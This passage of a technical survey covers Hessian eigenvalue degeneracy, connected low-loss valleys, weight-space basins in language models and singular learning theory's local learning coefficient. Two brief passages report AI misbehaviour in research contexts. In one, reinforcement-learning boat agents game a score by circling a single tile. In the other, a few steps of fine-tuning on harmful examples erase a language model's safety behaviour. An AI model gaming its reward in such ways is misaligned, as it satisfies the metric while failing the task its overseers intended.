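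For comparison, they copied the trained weights into a network without ReLU units and set the weak input directions to zero. This linear network has 900 high-curvature directions (100 input directions times nine independent differences between class scores). The remaining 409,980 directions form its null space. A random vector would have an overlap of about 0.998 with that null space, with a standard deviation of 0.0001.

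The leading 900 or so eigenvectors of the ReLU network's Hessian had almost no overlap with the linear network's null space, apart from nine outliers with higher overlaps. After about the 900th, the overlap rose to nearly 1. Kühn and Rosenow could compute only the top 5,000 eigenvectors, but these cover 95% of the linear network's 900-dimensional high-curvature subspace. The other 405,880 eigenvectors share the remaining 5%, so their average overlap with the null space must be about 0.9999.

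The null space contains two kinds of direction:

- 383,232 directions leave the linear network's function unchanged for every possible input. Inserting matrices between layers accounts for 32,768 of them and the softmax for 128. The other 350,336 are changes to the first layer that later layers cancel, which is possible because only nine combinations of the 128 hidden signals affect the probabilities.
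- 26,748 directions change the function, but only for inputs that vary along the 2,972 weak directions.

Most of the symmetry directions can be explained by either the architecture or the data, so these numbers don't show that architecture matters far more. The first layer has 380,416 weights attached to the weak input directions, which have on average about 0.4% of the variance of the strong ones. Changing those weights has little effect even in the ReLU network, whether or not the change is a symmetry of the linear network. Of the 383,232 symmetry directions, 353,668 change only these weights, which leaves 29,564 that depend on the architecture alone.

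The architecture is still needed to explain the change at 900. If weak inputs were the only cause of low curvature, as many as 30,464 directions could have been steep. On images with their original variances, the overlap changed gradually, the spectrum had no visible break at 900, and coverage fell to 88%. The test compares only directions, so it does not show how much of the remaining curvature comes from G and how much from R. The network was not at an exact critical point, where R might have mattered less.

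In a smaller experiment, a high overlap is less likely to occur by chance. A linear convolutional network slides an 11-weight filter along its input and combines the results with 190 further weights. The network has 11 continuous symmetries if the input wraps around at the ends, but only one of them is exact without wrapping. Even without wrapping, the eigenvectors with the 11 smallest eigenvalues had overlaps close to 1 with the original symmetry directions, compared with 0.055 for a random vector. The approximate symmetries clearly identify the low-curvature directions in this network, although it is tiny and linear.

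### Why the exact symmetries are too few

Arjevani counts only the symmetries that a ReLU network has at every setting of its weights, and finds that they usually explain a small share of the zero eigenvalues. In the 231-weight regression network described earlier, rescaling the 20 hidden units accounts for only 20 of the at least 120 zero eigenvalues at the minima studied. In a network with 100 inputs and hidden layers of 100 units, rescaling accounts for 200 of at least 10,200.

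The other zeros arise because the last two layers act as one linear map near those minima and so have the linear-network symmetry of Kühn and Rosenow. This symmetry is exact there but fails in parts of weight space where units in the second hidden layer switch off. The two papers' accounts of the role of symmetries are therefore closer than they seem, since Kühn and Rosenow include approximate symmetries and Arjevani treats the locally exact ones as a separate category.

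### How symmetry makes eigenvalues repeat

A permutation symmetry can force eigenvalues to be equal, but it does not by itself make any of them zero. Suppose a permutation P of the weights leaves the Hessian unchanged, so that PᵀHP = H. If Hv = λv, then H(Pv) = λPv, so Pv is an eigenvector with the same eigenvalue. If such permutations map v to several linearly independent vectors, λ is a repeated eigenvalue.

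A Hessian can have symmetries that the weights at which it is computed lack. For example, the function w₁w₂ + w₁w₃ + w₂w₃ has a Hessian with zeros on the diagonal and ones elsewhere, and its eigenvalues are 2, −1 and −1. Permuting the weights leaves this Hessian unchanged but can turn the eigenvector (1, −1, 0) into (0, 1, −1), which is why −1 appears twice. The Hessian is the same everywhere, even at the point (1, 2, 5), which every permutation except the identity changes. Arjevani argues that the usual method, which looks for symmetries that leave the weights unchanged, misses most symmetries of network Hessians. Arjevani instead proposes combining symmetries in how the outputs respond to small weight changes with symmetries of the data.

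To explain the full spectrum, Arjevani first alters the network or data slightly to get a "reference" with more symmetry. The reference Hessian has a large null space and only a few distinct eigenvalues, many of them repeated. Undoing the alteration breaks the symmetry, and the repeated eigenvalues split into the clusters and outliers seen in the original network.

### The two-cluster example

This example uses the two Gaussian clusters from the 2016 experiments, centred at (1, 1) and (−1, −1). The network has two hidden layers of two units each and two outputs. Let s = x₁ + x₂. At the minima that training consistently reached, the first hidden layer computes max(0, s) and max(0, −s), the second passes these values on, and the outputs are −s and s. The second hidden layer's weight matrix has rows (1, −p) and (−q, 1), with p and q positive.

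Without biases there are 12 weights and eight zero eigenvalues. Four of the zeros come from rescaling the four hidden units and two come from the softmax. The last two come from p and q, which have no effect because max(0, s) and max(0, −s) are never both positive. Each unit in the second layer receives its negative signal only when its positive signal is zero, so its ReLU then outputs zero. Unlike in the regression network, exact symmetries of the weights account for most of the null space here.

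The four non-zero eigenvalues form two equal pairs, at about 0.21 and 0.12. Reversing every input and swapping the labels leaves the data distribution unchanged but swaps the roles of the two units in each hidden layer. Changing one unit's weights therefore has the same curvature as the matching change to the other's, and the two changes do not interact because the units are never active on the same input. The swap also exchanges p and q, so it changes the weights unless p and q are equal, but the Hessian stays the same because it does not depend on either.

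The reference that Arjevani uses for the full network also includes the hidden layers' biases. It has 16 weights, ten zero eigenvalues and three equal pairs. Adding the two output biases gives 18 weights, the size of the smallest network that Sagun, Bottou and LeCun trained on these clusters. Raising both biases together has no effect, so only their difference adds a direction that matters. By the Cauchy interlacing theorem, adding one direction leaves one eigenvalue of each pair unchanged and can only raise the other. Two of the pairs split and one stays equal, which gives 12 zero eigenvalues and six non-zero ones. The top pair becomes the two isolated outliers that the 2016 paper reported.

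For k clusters with randomly placed centres, the reference is a nearby arrangement with the centres at right angles to one another. Its Hessian has an eigenvalue repeated k − 1 times, which splits into k − 1 outliers when the centres return to their original positions. This may explain why the number of outliers follows the number of classes. At the reference minima that Arjevani studies, only 2k − 1 eigenvalues stay away from zero as k grows. With 15 clusters, 15 inputs, hidden layers of 30 units and no biases, that is 29 out of 1,800. Symmetry determines which eigenvalues are equal. To show that most of the eigenvalues are small, Arjevani also needs a separate estimate of how strongly each group of directions responds to the data.

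### The evidence for larger networks

Kühn and Rosenow explain where the bulk directions lie and attribute the largest outliers to mean gradients. Arjevani also covers the outliers and gives exact counts, but mostly for small networks or minima written out by hand. The evidence from real images is less exact. In a network trained on MNIST, Arjevani found groups of nearly equal eigenvalues in the last one or two layers only when measuring distances between weights in a way that respects the symmetry among classes. With ordinary distances, which give the usual spectrum, the groups spread into clusters.

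Neither paper tests its explanation on a large transformer, the type of network behind current language models. Kühn and Rosenow expect their mechanism to apply to the fully connected parts of transformers but report no measurements on them. Arjevani analyses one attention head (the part of a transformer that combines information from different tokens) on an artificial task of adding 1 or −1 to a number. The head has 3h trainable weights, where h is the number of values representing each token. At one solution chosen by hand, all but three of the 3h eigenvalues are zero.

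Full-size attention layers have some exact linear symmetries. A head compares tokens through the product of two matrices, called query and key, so in the basic design, inserting a matrix and its inverse between them leaves the output unchanged. The same is true of the value and output matrices, which carry information from one token to another. In a standard layer with 32 heads, these symmetries give only about one flat direction for every 64 attention weights, so explaining a much larger bulk of near-zero eigenvalues by symmetry would require approximate symmetries.

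Testing for those with the overlap method would take a lot of computation, because the method needs at least as many leading eigenvectors as the linear comparison has steep directions. A linear map from 1,000 features to scores for 8,192 tokens has about 8.2 million steep directions. Meterez and colleagues used a model with a vocabulary of that size and ran 1,200 Lanczos steps, which can produce at most 1,200 eigenvectors.

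## How far can the weights move along low-curvature directions?

Surplus weights, uneven data and symmetries can explain why so many eigenvalues are near zero, but an eigenvalue measures curvature only at the current weights. The strongest claims about flatness are about what happens farther away. In 2016 Sagun, Bottou and LeCun suggested that Hessians as degenerate as theirs may imply "flat regions across space, at the global scale". The 2017 follow-up by Sagun and colleagues likewise described large connected regions of low loss instead of separate basins. Near-zero eigenvalues don't guarantee that the loss stays low over a distance or that the low regions around different solutions connect, and this picture requires both.

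### Valleys that bend

In the two-weight network with loss ½(ab − 1)², a straight step from (1, 1) along the zero eigenvector raises the loss because the valley ab = 1 bends away from it. The same happens in any curved valley. Suppose the floor of a valley bends like a circle of radius r, and the loss curves upwards across the valley with eigenvalue λ. After a short straight step of length d, the floor lies about d²/(2r) to one side, so the loss has risen by about

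½λ(d²/2r)² = λd⁴/(8r²)

At (1, 1), λ is 2 and r is √2, which gives the d⁴/8 found earlier.

The eigenvalue in this formula belongs to the steep direction, so the outliers help determine how far the weights can move along a zero-curvature direction before the loss rises substantially. With λ = 100 and r = 10, a step of 0.1 raises the loss by about 0.00001, and a step of 2 raises it by about 2.

Short steps with corrections avoid most of this increase in loss. At any point on the curve, the zero eigenvector is (a, −b), and a step of s times that vector raises the loss to s⁴/2. One step with s = 1 raises it to 0.5. Ten steps with s = 0.1, each followed by a small correction back to the curve, never raise the loss above 0.00005, and they reach about (2.6, 0.38). By then the zero eigenvector has turned by about 37 degrees, so the original direction is no longer flat.

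Minima can be disconnected even when each one has a direction of zero curvature. The curve ab = 1 has a second branch through (−1, −1), where the network computes the same function. Any path from (1, 1) to (−1, −1) crosses a point where a or b is zero, and the loss there is 0.5. A second hidden unit removes this barrier. The output is then (a₁b₁ + a₂b₂)x, and setting a₁ = b₁ = cos φ and a₂ = b₂ = sin φ keeps the sum at 1 for every φ. As φ goes from 0 to 180 degrees, the first unit's weights go from (1, 1) to (−1, −1) at zero loss.

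Extra units can therefore connect valleys, as Sagun and colleagues supposed. *Essentially No Barriers in Neural Network Energy Landscape* (Draxler, Veschgini and colleagues, 2018) cites a similar result by Ballard and colleagues, who found high barriers between the minima of a network with three hidden units, but none after adding more units.

### The cost of a random step

A step in a random direction also incurs the combined cost of all the small eigenvalues. Suppose every weight shifts by an independent random amount with mean zero and variance s². In the second-order expansion, the slope term averages to zero, and so do the products of shifts in different weights. What remains is

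average rise in loss ≈ ½s² tr(H)

where tr(H) is the trace of the Hessian.

Suppose a Hessian has 10 outlier eigenvalues of 100 and 10 million bulk eigenvalues of 0.001. The outliers add 1,000 to the trace and the bulk adds 10,000. If each weight receives independent, zero-mean noise with standard deviation s = 0.01, the loss rises by 0.55 on average, and 0.5 of that comes from directions that a plot of the spectrum would show as a spike at zero.

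Random steps still raise the loss very little for their length. This one has a length of about 32, and a step of only 0.1 along an outlier eigenvector would raise the loss by about the same amount.

Random directions also all raise the loss by nearly the same amount. If the shifts are Gaussian and the slope is zero, the standard deviation of the rise is s²√(Σλ²/2), summing over all eigenvalues. Here it is about 0.02, or 4% of the average rise. A few random directions are therefore enough to estimate the average, but they will almost never reveal the ten steep directions.

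All these figures rely on the second-order expansion, which can overstate or understate how much a long step raises the loss, so how far the weights can move has to be measured. Ma, Kunin and colleagues (2022), in *Beyond the Quadratic Approximation*, observed that the loss near a minimum grows more slowly than a quadratic. For example, the function √(1 + 100w²) − 1 has a second derivative of 100 at w = 0, which predicts a rise of 50 at w = 1, but the actual rise is about 9. Ma and colleagues attribute the slower growth partly to training data of different magnitudes.

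### Straight lines and curved paths between solutions

The earliest measurements compared the loss at two solutions with the loss on the straight line between them. Sagun, Bottou and LeCun trained two copies of a network from the same starting weights, one on the full dataset at each step and the other on small random batches. The loss along the line between them stayed flat even as the copies moved apart. When the networks started from different weights, the loss along the line also fell during training, but it was less flat.

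The 2017 experiment addressed other researchers' reports that large-batch training ends in sharp basins and small-batch training in wide ones. Sagun and colleagues trained AlexNet, an image classifier, on CIFAR-10 for 25,000 steps with batches of 1,000 images, then another 25,000 with batches of 32. The loss jumped after the switch, as if training had left one basin for another, and accuracy ended about one percentage point higher. But there was no loss barrier on the straight line between the weights at the end of each phase.

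The second run started from the first run's final weights, so the two solutions were related. Sagun and colleagues chose this design because networks trained separately can have similar hidden units in a different order, which can create a loss barrier on the straight line between their weights. Their result is good evidence that solutions of different quality can lie in the same valley, but we can infer little from it about solutions reached from different starting points.

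Garipov, Izmailov and colleagues (2018), in *Loss Surfaces, Mode Connectivity, and Fast Ensembling of DNNs*, tested independently trained networks. They joined two sets of weights, w₁ and w₂, with the curve

(1 − t)²w₁ + 2t(1 − t)θ + t²w₂

where t runs from 0 to 1 and θ is a third set of weights that bends the curve. To find θ, they repeatedly picked a random t and took a gradient step on θ to lower the loss at that point. The table gives their training losses, which include a penalty on large weights. The last column compares the length of the curve with that of the straight line.

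| Network and data | Endpoints | Highest on straight line | Highest on curve | Relative length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16, CIFAR-10 | 0.04 | 2.57 | 0.04 | 1.55 |
| ResNet-158, CIFAR-10 | 0.015 | 2.61 | 0.022 | 2.13 |
| Wide ResNet, CIFAR-10 | 0.035 | 2.20 | 0.038 | 1.83 |
| VGG-16, CIFAR-100 | 0.14 | 4.94 | 0.14 | 1.52 |

In the middle of the first straight line, the network got 90% of test images wrong, which is no better than guessing among ten classes. The curve avoided this barrier completely and was only about 50% longer than the line.

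Draxler and colleagues reached the same conclusion with a method from chemistry. They placed a chain of intermediate networks between two solutions and used gradient descent to move each one only at right angles to the chain, which kept it from sliding back to an endpoint. They connected ten solutions for each architecture. Training loss along the paths stayed close to its value at the solutions, while test error rose slightly. They concluded that minima are best seen as points on one connected manifold of low loss.

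Both methods search for a low-loss path, so they can show that one exists but not how wide the low-loss region around it is. At each point, a path follows only one of millions of directions. The region could be broad, or it could be a network of narrow passages. Garipov and colleagues found that the paths are not unique. They joined the same two VGG-16 solutions with two different paths, each made of two straight segments. The corners of these paths were 29.6 apart, compared with 50 between the endpoints.

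Predictions also changed along the curves. Averaging the predictions of one endpoint and a network 40% of the way along the curve gave as low a test error as averaging the predictions of the two endpoints. This would not happen if the curve only rescaled the weights.

The view that low-loss regions are connected is still current. In *Deep Learning Theory through the Lens of Statistical Physics*, Huang and Deng (2026) describe the landscape as "percolating wide valleys rather than discrete basins". They cite Nguyen's proof that, in networks with piecewise-linear units such as ReLU and enough surplus weights, the weights with loss below any given level form a connected, unbounded set. But such a set need not be wide. One branch of ab = 1 is connected and unbounded but has no width, and the strip of low loss around it is about a seventh as wide at (10, 0.1) as at (1, 1). Judging the size of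 a low-loss region requires its volume, which can't be determined from a path or from this proof.

### Following the valley in a trained network

In *Traversing the solution space of neural networks with Hessian Null Space Continuation*, Huang, Ostrow and colleagues (2026) apply the method of short steps and corrections to full-size networks. They start from a trained network and define a new loss as half the mean squared difference between the original and altered networks' outputs on a fixed set of inputs. This loss starts at its minimum of zero, so its Hessian there has no negative eigenvalues.

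Each round takes a small step along directions whose eigenvalues are below a chosen fraction of the largest eigenvalue. This fraction ranges from 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻³, depending on the experiment. A few steps of gradient descent then restore the outputs. If the loss stays above a threshold, the procedure recomputes the flat directions. It needs these corrections for the same reasons as on the curve ab = 1.

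In one experiment, they used a vision transformer with 22 million weights, trained to classify ImageNet images. They steered the walk to change the network's internal activity as much as possible while keeping its outputs the same on 512 photographs. The weights changed by only 1.3% of their overall length, and ImageNet accuracy fell by less than 1%. Yet by their similarity measure, the network's internal activity became less like the original's than an untrained transformer's was. This is strong evidence that a network's internal activity can change a great deal while its outputs change little. It is weaker evidence for long flat directions, because the distance was short and the walk needed repeated corrections.

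The same method can hold a reward constant instead of the outputs. Huang and colleagues trained ten small networks to steer a boat clockwise around a track, then moved each network through weight space while keeping a different score nearly constant. This score rewarded the boat for entering marked tiles. Three of the ten networks ended up steering the boat on and off a single tile, which kept the score high but made no progress around the track.

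They also counted flat directions in image classifiers trained on subsets of CIFAR-100. They set the eigenvalue cut-off so that moving the weights by 1% of their length along a flat direction would change the outputs by no more than a fixed tolerance. The share of flat directions grew with the width of the network and shrank as they added classes. The directions that the walk followed were also steeper on harder tasks. Surplus capacity therefore seems to give the weights more room to move without changing the outputs much, although the count relies on the second-order expansion.

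### A random walk through the bulk

*Hessian Surgery* reports a walk with no corrections in a ResNet-50 with 23,555,082 weights, trained on CIFAR-10. The walk began in a random direction perpendicular to the top nine Hessian eigenvectors. Before each of 20 steps of length 0.1, those eigenvectors were recomputed and the direction was adjusted to stay perpendicular to them. The loss went from 0.5295 to 0.5293 and accuracy from 84.98% to 84.96%. The paper calls the bulk a "flat valley" and describes the move as substantial.

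The distance was small. The paper reports it as 2.0, the most that twenty steps of 0.1 can cover. Spread evenly over all the weights, that changes each one by about 0.0004. The paper also gives 2.0 as the ratio of the distance to the length of the weight vector, which could be true only if that vector had length 1.

Avoiding the outliers also made almost no difference. The eight clear outliers add up to about 2,300, so they contribute about 0.0001 to the curvature in a random direction (2,300 divided by 23.6 million). Over a distance of 2, that raises the loss by about 0.0002. An unrestricted random walk should therefore have looked equally flat. The experiment shows that moving this far in a typical direction barely raises the loss, but it gives little evidence about any special property of the bulk.

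The result is also hard to reconcile with the paper's estimate of the median bulk eigenvalue, 0.0134. If the mean were the same, the second-order expansion would predict a rise in loss of about 0.027, but the loss changed by less than 0.001. Negative eigenvalues or a slight downhill slope could have cancelled the rise, or the estimated median may be too high. Without such a slope, a change of less than 0.001 implies an average curvature below 0.0005. But even an average of 0.0005 would add up to about 12,000 over 23.6 million directions, five times the sum of the outliers.

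Directed moves can behave differently from random ones. In the same paper, fine-tuning an adjusted version of the model at right angles to its top nine directions lowered accuracy on cats from 76.1% to 71.0%.

### Random and worst-case directions in language models

Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling the Basin-Like Loss Landscape in Large Language Models*, moved the weights much further. They added Gaussian noise to every weight in models with 7 to 8 billion weights and tested general knowledge, mathematics, coding and safety. The scores did not change until the noise passed a certain level, and then they collapsed. The region where scores stayed stable, called a basin, grew with model size. In a model with 0.5 billion weights, the scores declined smoothly as the noise increased.

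To check that a few random directions were representative, they ran a statistical test on Qwen2.5-7B with a set of harmful requests. With 99% confidence, more than 90% of random directions left the safety score unchanged at a noise level of 0.01 per weight. Across 7 billion weights, this noise moves the model a distance of about 840 in weight space. The similarity between random directions is expected from the trace calculation.

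Chen and colleagues also used gradient steps to search for the most damaging direction of the same length. Along it, every capability had collapsed by the smallest distance they tested. A theorem in the paper gives a sense of the gap. It limits how far a fine-tuning move of distance d can lower the average score of randomly perturbed copies of the model. If that average starts at p with noise level σ, it stays at or above

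Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − d/σ)

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z. With p = 0.9 and σ = 0.003, the guarantee drops to 0.5 at a distance of about 0.004. The noise itself moves the weights by about 250, some 65,000 times as far. The theorem assumes the worst about every direction, so real fine-tuning can go much further, but wide basins in random directions give very little protection against a chosen one.

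The basins also depend on Chen and colleagues' choice to score each answer as right or wrong. When they used measures based on the model's probabilities, the landscape was smooth and had no flat floor. Inside a basin, the wording of answers often changed while the final answer stayed correct. The benchmark score is therefore constant within a basin, but the loss and the predictions are not.

Fine-tuning directions fell between random and worst-case directions. Ten steps of training on harmful examples destroyed the safety score but left mathematics, coding and general knowledge intact, so the same direction was steep for safety and flat for the other three measures.

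### Removing low-curvature components

An average over a large dataset can hide this kind of difference. Suppose a direction has curvature 100 for one example in 10,000 and none for the rest. Its average curvature is 0.01, so a step of length 1 raises the average loss by only 0.005 but raises the loss on that one example by 50. Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues (2025), in *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature*, propose that each passage a language model has memorised depends on its own steep directions, whose curvature nearly vanishes in the average, while skills that many examples share produce consistently high curvature.

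To test this, they removed low-curvature components from OLMo-2 7B, an open language model. They estimated curvature with K-FAC, which approximates the Fisher matrix separately for each weight matrix W. It uses two smaller matrices, the average of aaᵀ for the signals a entering the layer and the average of ggᵀ for the gradients g at its output. If v is an eigenvector of the first with eigenvalue μ, and u is one of the second with eigenvalue λ, then the component uvᵀ of W has estimated curvature λμ.

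They wrote W as a sum of such components, kept those with the highest curvature until they made up 60% of the total, and set the others to zero. They did this to two weight matrices in each of three layers. The edited model kept the following shares of its original performance:

| Task | Performance kept |
|---|---|
| Logical reasoning | 95–106% |
| Questions with the source text supplied | 93–99% |
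| Factual questions from memory | 74–86% |
| Mathematics | 66–74% |
| Reciting memorised text | 3–16% |

The low-curvature components clearly affected the model's output. The model recited 99.9% of the memorised training passages exactly before the edit and 3.4% after it. On ordinary text, perplexity (the exponential of the average loss per token) rose from 19.04 to 22.84, a loss increase of 0.18. In one arithmetic problem, the edited model wrote out the same steps as the original but then added 20, 80 and 160 to get 220 instead of 260. The edit impaired recall of rare facts, such as the names of company chief executives, far more than recall of common ones.

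This is consistent with the basins that Chen and colleagues found. Random noise rarely lines up with the few directions that a particular passage depends on, whereas removing a component deletes whatever training stored in it, no matter how far that moves the weights.

However, the edit does not directly test near-zero eigenvalues. The removed components held up to 40% of the estimated curvature, so some may have been far from flat. K-FAC also ignores interactions between layers. It may also be possible to find these components without using curvature, since Merullo and colleagues reduced recitation to 3.0% by removing the smallest singular components of the weight matrices in one layer. They leave open whether arithmetic fails because the model had memorised the sums or because precise calculation needs specialised directions that few other inputs use.

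## What does the Hessian miss when its eigenvalues are zero?

Paths and random walks cannot measure the volume of a low-loss region, but if every eigenvalue λᵢ of the Hessian at a minimum is positive, the Hessian gives this volume directly. To second order, the weights whose loss is less than ε above the minimum fill an ellipsoid with half-width √(2ε/λᵢ) along eigenvector i, and its volume is

V(ε) = C_p (2ε)^(p/2) / √(det H)

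Here C_p is the volume of a ball of radius 1 in p dimensions, and the determinant det H is the product of the eigenvalues. If even one eigenvalue is zero, det H is zero and the formula gives an infinite volume, no matter how the loss changes farther along that direction. Measures of flatness that use log det H are then undefined, because zero has no logarithm. Statisticians call the underlying method the Laplace approximation. Murfet, Wei and colleagues (2020) argue in *Deep Learning is Singular, and That's Good* that it is invalid for neural networks.

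Tiny eigenvalues make the formula unreliable even when none is exactly zero. Reducing a million eigenvalues from 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁹ lowers log det H by 6.9 million, although few measurements are precise enough to distinguish the two values.

A zero eigenvalue also does not show whether a minimum is isolated, such as that of w⁴, or lies in a valley of minima, such as the curve ab = 1.

### Volume as a power of the tolerance

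The mathematician Sumio Watanabe built singular learning theory around the rate at which the low-loss volume shrinks as the tolerance ε shrinks. A model is singular if different weights can give the same predictions, or if its Fisher matrix has a zero eigenvalue somewhere. Neural networks are singular in both ways. For analytic losses, which equal their own power series near every point, Watanabe showed that as ε approaches zero

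V(ε) ≈ c ε^k (log 1/ε)^(m−1)

where c is a constant, k is a positive fraction and m is a whole number, usually 1. Lau, Furman and colleagues (2023), in *The Local Learning Coefficient*, apply this to a small neighbourhood of one minimum and call k the local learning coefficient. Most papers write it as λ, which stands for an eigenvalue here.

When all p eigenvalues are positive, k is p/2 and the eigenvalues' sizes affect only c. When m is 1, halving the tolerance divides the volume by 2^k, so the low-loss volume around a minimum shrinks more slowly when k is small.

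### Four worked cases

For the loss x² with one weight, x² < ε means that x lies between −√ε and √ε. The length of this interval is 2ε^½, so k = ½.

Substituting x = ε^½u and y = ε^¼v turns x² + y⁴ < ε into u² + v⁴ < 1, which does not involve ε. The area is therefore a constant times ε^(½ + ¼), so k = ¾. The quartic direction adds ¼ to k, whereas a quadratic direction would add ½ and an exactly flat one would add nothing. Cutting the tolerance ε by a factor of 10,000 divides the area by 1,000, compared with 10,000 for x² + y² and 100 for x² alone.

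The loss x²y² is, apart from a factor of ½, the loss of the two-weight network when its target is 0 instead of 1. All its second derivatives vanish at the origin, yet the loss is zero only on the two axes and rises as t⁴/4 along the diagonal. In the square where x and y run from −1 to 1, the low-loss region is a cross whose arms narrow away from the centre. In the quarter where both are positive, y can take any value up to 1 while x is below √ε, and is limited to √ε/x beyond that. The total area is therefore

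4(√ε + ∫ √ε/x dx) = 4√ε (1 + ½ log 1/ε)

with the integral running from √ε to 1. This gives k = ½, with a logarithm (m = 2). At ε = 0.0001 the area is about 0.22, against 0.04 for the loss x² in the same square.

The last case is the curved valley of ½(ab − 1)². Near (1, 1), we can replace the coordinates a and b with u = ab − 1 and a. This change is smooth and reversible, so it scales areas only by factors between two positive constants, which leaves k unchanged. The loss becomes ½u², which does not depend on a, so k = ½. The loss grows quartically along a straight line in the direction of the zero eigenvector, but this does not affect k. *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale* (Ji, Wang and Sun, 2026) makes the same point with the loss (y + x²)², which is zero along the curve y = −x². For this loss k = ½, but fixing y at 0 leaves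 x⁴, for which k = ¼.

| Loss | Hessian eigenvalues at the minimum | Half the rank | Coefficient k |
|---|---|---|---|
| x² | 2 | ½ | ½ |
| x² + y⁴ | 2, 0 | ½ | ¾ |
| x²y² | 0, 0 | 0 | ½, with a logarithm |
| ½(ab − 1)² | 2, 0 | ½ | ½ |

### Why half the rank is a lower bound

The coefficient is never smaller than half the Hessian's rank, because terms that the Hessian misses can only shrink the low-loss region. If the Hessian at a minimum has r positive eigenvalues, a result called the splitting lemma supplies smooth coordinates in which the loss above the minimum is

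u₁² + … + u_r² + S(v)

where v stands for the other p − r coordinates, and S is never negative and has no second-order part. Wherever this sum is below ε, the u terms alone are below ε as well. The volume is therefore at most a constant times ε^(r/2), which makes k at least r/2. There is also an upper limit of p/2. A smooth loss rises at most quadratically near a minimum, so the low-loss region always contains a ball whose radius is proportional to √ε.

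Bushnaq, Mendel and colleagues (2024) stated the lower bound in *Using Degeneracy in the Loss Landscape for Mechanistic Interpretability*. In November 2026, Muta and Imaizumi rigorously proved it in *Singularity-Induced Local Complexity for High-Dimensional Learning Models* for every local minimum of the expected loss, provided the loss is analytic.

One of their examples has a gap between the two sides of the inequality. A linear network with 3 inputs, 2 hidden units and 10 outputs has 26 weights, and the target needs only one hidden unit. The spare unit contributes nothing if its incoming weights, its outgoing weights or both are zero. The network computes the same function in all three cases, but its Hessian differs:

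| Weights of the spare unit that are zero | Rank of the Hessian | 2k |
|---|---|---|
| Incoming | 14 | 14 |
| Outgoing | 21 | 21 |
| Both | 12 | 14 |

In the last row, the spare unit adds a term to the loss like |u|²|v|², a higher-dimensional version of x²y² where u has two components and v has nine. This term has no curvature at the minimum in any of the 11 directions, but it adds 1 to k.

Muta and Imaizumi also tested small nonlinear networks, using estimated coefficients. With smooth GELU units, 2k was roughly an upper bound on the number of large eigenvalues. With ReLU units, which are not analytic, the results did not clearly support the inequality. Muta and Imaizumi suggest using 2k to decide which eigenvalues to treat as zero. But the theorem bounds the number of all positive eigenvalues, however small. An estimate that covers only the large ones must therefore reflect a finite tolerance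 rather than the limit in which k is defined.

### Estimating the coefficient by sampling

*Exact Algebraic Computation of Learning Coefficients for Two-Dimensional Singular Models* (2026) gives an algorithm that finds k exactly for any polynomial in two weights. Large networks need an estimate. Lau and colleagues draw weights w near the trained weights w*, with probability proportional to

exp(−τL(w) − ½γ|w − w*|²)

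where τ = n/log n for n training examples. The first term favours low loss, and the second keeps the draws close to w*. The estimate is

k ≈ τ × [average loss of the draws − L(w*)]

We can see why this works by ignoring the γ term and assuming that V(ε) = cε^k. The volume of weights whose loss is between ε and ε + dε above the minimum is then proportional to ε^(k−1)dε. Weighting this volume by exp(−τε) gives a gamma distribution over ε with mean k/τ, and multiplying that mean by τ gives k.

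Lau and colleagues produce the draws with stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics (SGLD). Each step follows the gradient on a small batch of data, pulls the weights back towards w* and adds random noise, which takes about as much computation as an ordinary training step. They tested the method on deep linear networks, for which Miki Aoyagi had derived exact coefficients, and the estimates were accurate for networks with up to 100 million weights. The test was favourable because the data had almost no noise and they could tune the sampler against known answers. The largest networks needed five times as many steps as the smallest ones, and each step had to be 25 times smaller.

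If the sampler's steps are too small or too few, the draws stay too close to w* and the estimate is too low. Steps that are too large can inflate the estimate or make the calculation overflow. If γ is large, the pull towards w* masks the landscape's effect on the draws. Even with good settings, it remains a conjecture that the estimate converges to the true coefficient. *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* (2026) adds that a constant step size probably leaves a bias however long the sampler runs.

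Settings that work for one network can also fail on another. In *Measuring Dead Directions* (2026), settings from a different network gave an estimate of 157 ± 57, and the estimate for a single inactive unit was negative. *Using physics-inspired Singular Learning Theory to understand grokking & other phase transitions* (2025) needed step sizes that differed by a factor of 300 across five experiments.

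Training may also stop before it reaches a minimum, especially along degenerate directions. On the loss x⁴/4, gradient descent with a learning rate of 0.1 needs about 50,000 steps to go from x = 0.1 to x = 0.01, compared with 22 steps on x²/2. Bai, Zhao and colleagues (2026) prove in *Towards Understanding Adam Convergence on Highly Degenerate Polynomials* that the optimiser Adam can avoid this slowdown by enlarging its steps as the gradient shrinks.

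In *Noise-Debiased Thermodynamic Variance for Local Learning Coefficient Probes*, Cai (2026) calculates that on a slope with gradient g and no curvature, the estimate is −τ²|g|²/γ, which is negative and depends on γ. Using the variance of the loss instead, which is k/τ² for the gamma distribution, removes the need for a reference loss. But noise from measuring the loss on small batches then inflates the result. In Cai's MNIST networks, this noise made up 77.5% of the raw variance after 40 passes through the data. Subtracting it revealed a fall and later rise during training.

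These problems affect the coefficient's best-known use, following a network through training. *Math for AI safety* (2026) describes sudden jumps in the estimate when new internal structure forms. Ji and colleagues cite a 2025 paper by Jesse Hoogland and others in which the estimate marked stages of learning in small transformers. One stage was the emergence of in-context learning, the ability to use earlier text in a prompt to predict what follows. A network in the middle of training is rarely at a minimum, so these values are not true coefficients. A jump can still mark a real change in the landscape if the sampler settings stay the same.

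### Quartic terms in a billion-weight model

In November 2026 Ji and colleagues tested whether such estimates contain anything beyond the eigenvalues of the Fisher matrix. They used all 154 checkpoints saved during the training of Pythia-1B, a language model with a billion weights. At each checkpoint, they moved the weights of one attention head or fully connected block at a time and measured the KL divergence from the checkpoint's own predictions on strings of nested brackets. The checkpoint is an exact minimum of this divergence, and the Hessian there is the Fisher matrix.

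Let K(r) be the average divergence for random Gaussian displacements of scale r, where r = 1 would change each weight by about its typical size. Opposite displacements are equally likely, so the odd powers of r cancel:

K(r) = Ar² + Br⁴ + …

A is half the trace of the Fisher matrix, and B is the first term that the matrix misses. Since 4K(r/2) = Ar² + ¼Br⁴, up to higher powers,

K(r) − 4K(r/2) = ¾Br⁴

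which gives B without requiring an estimate of A.

At r = 0.025, the median gap between K(r) and Ar² was only 0.04%. We can infer little about flat directions from this gap alone. For the loss x² + y⁴, K(r) is r² + 3r⁴, so at the same r the quartic part is only 0.19% of the quadratic part, even though the y direction has no curvature.

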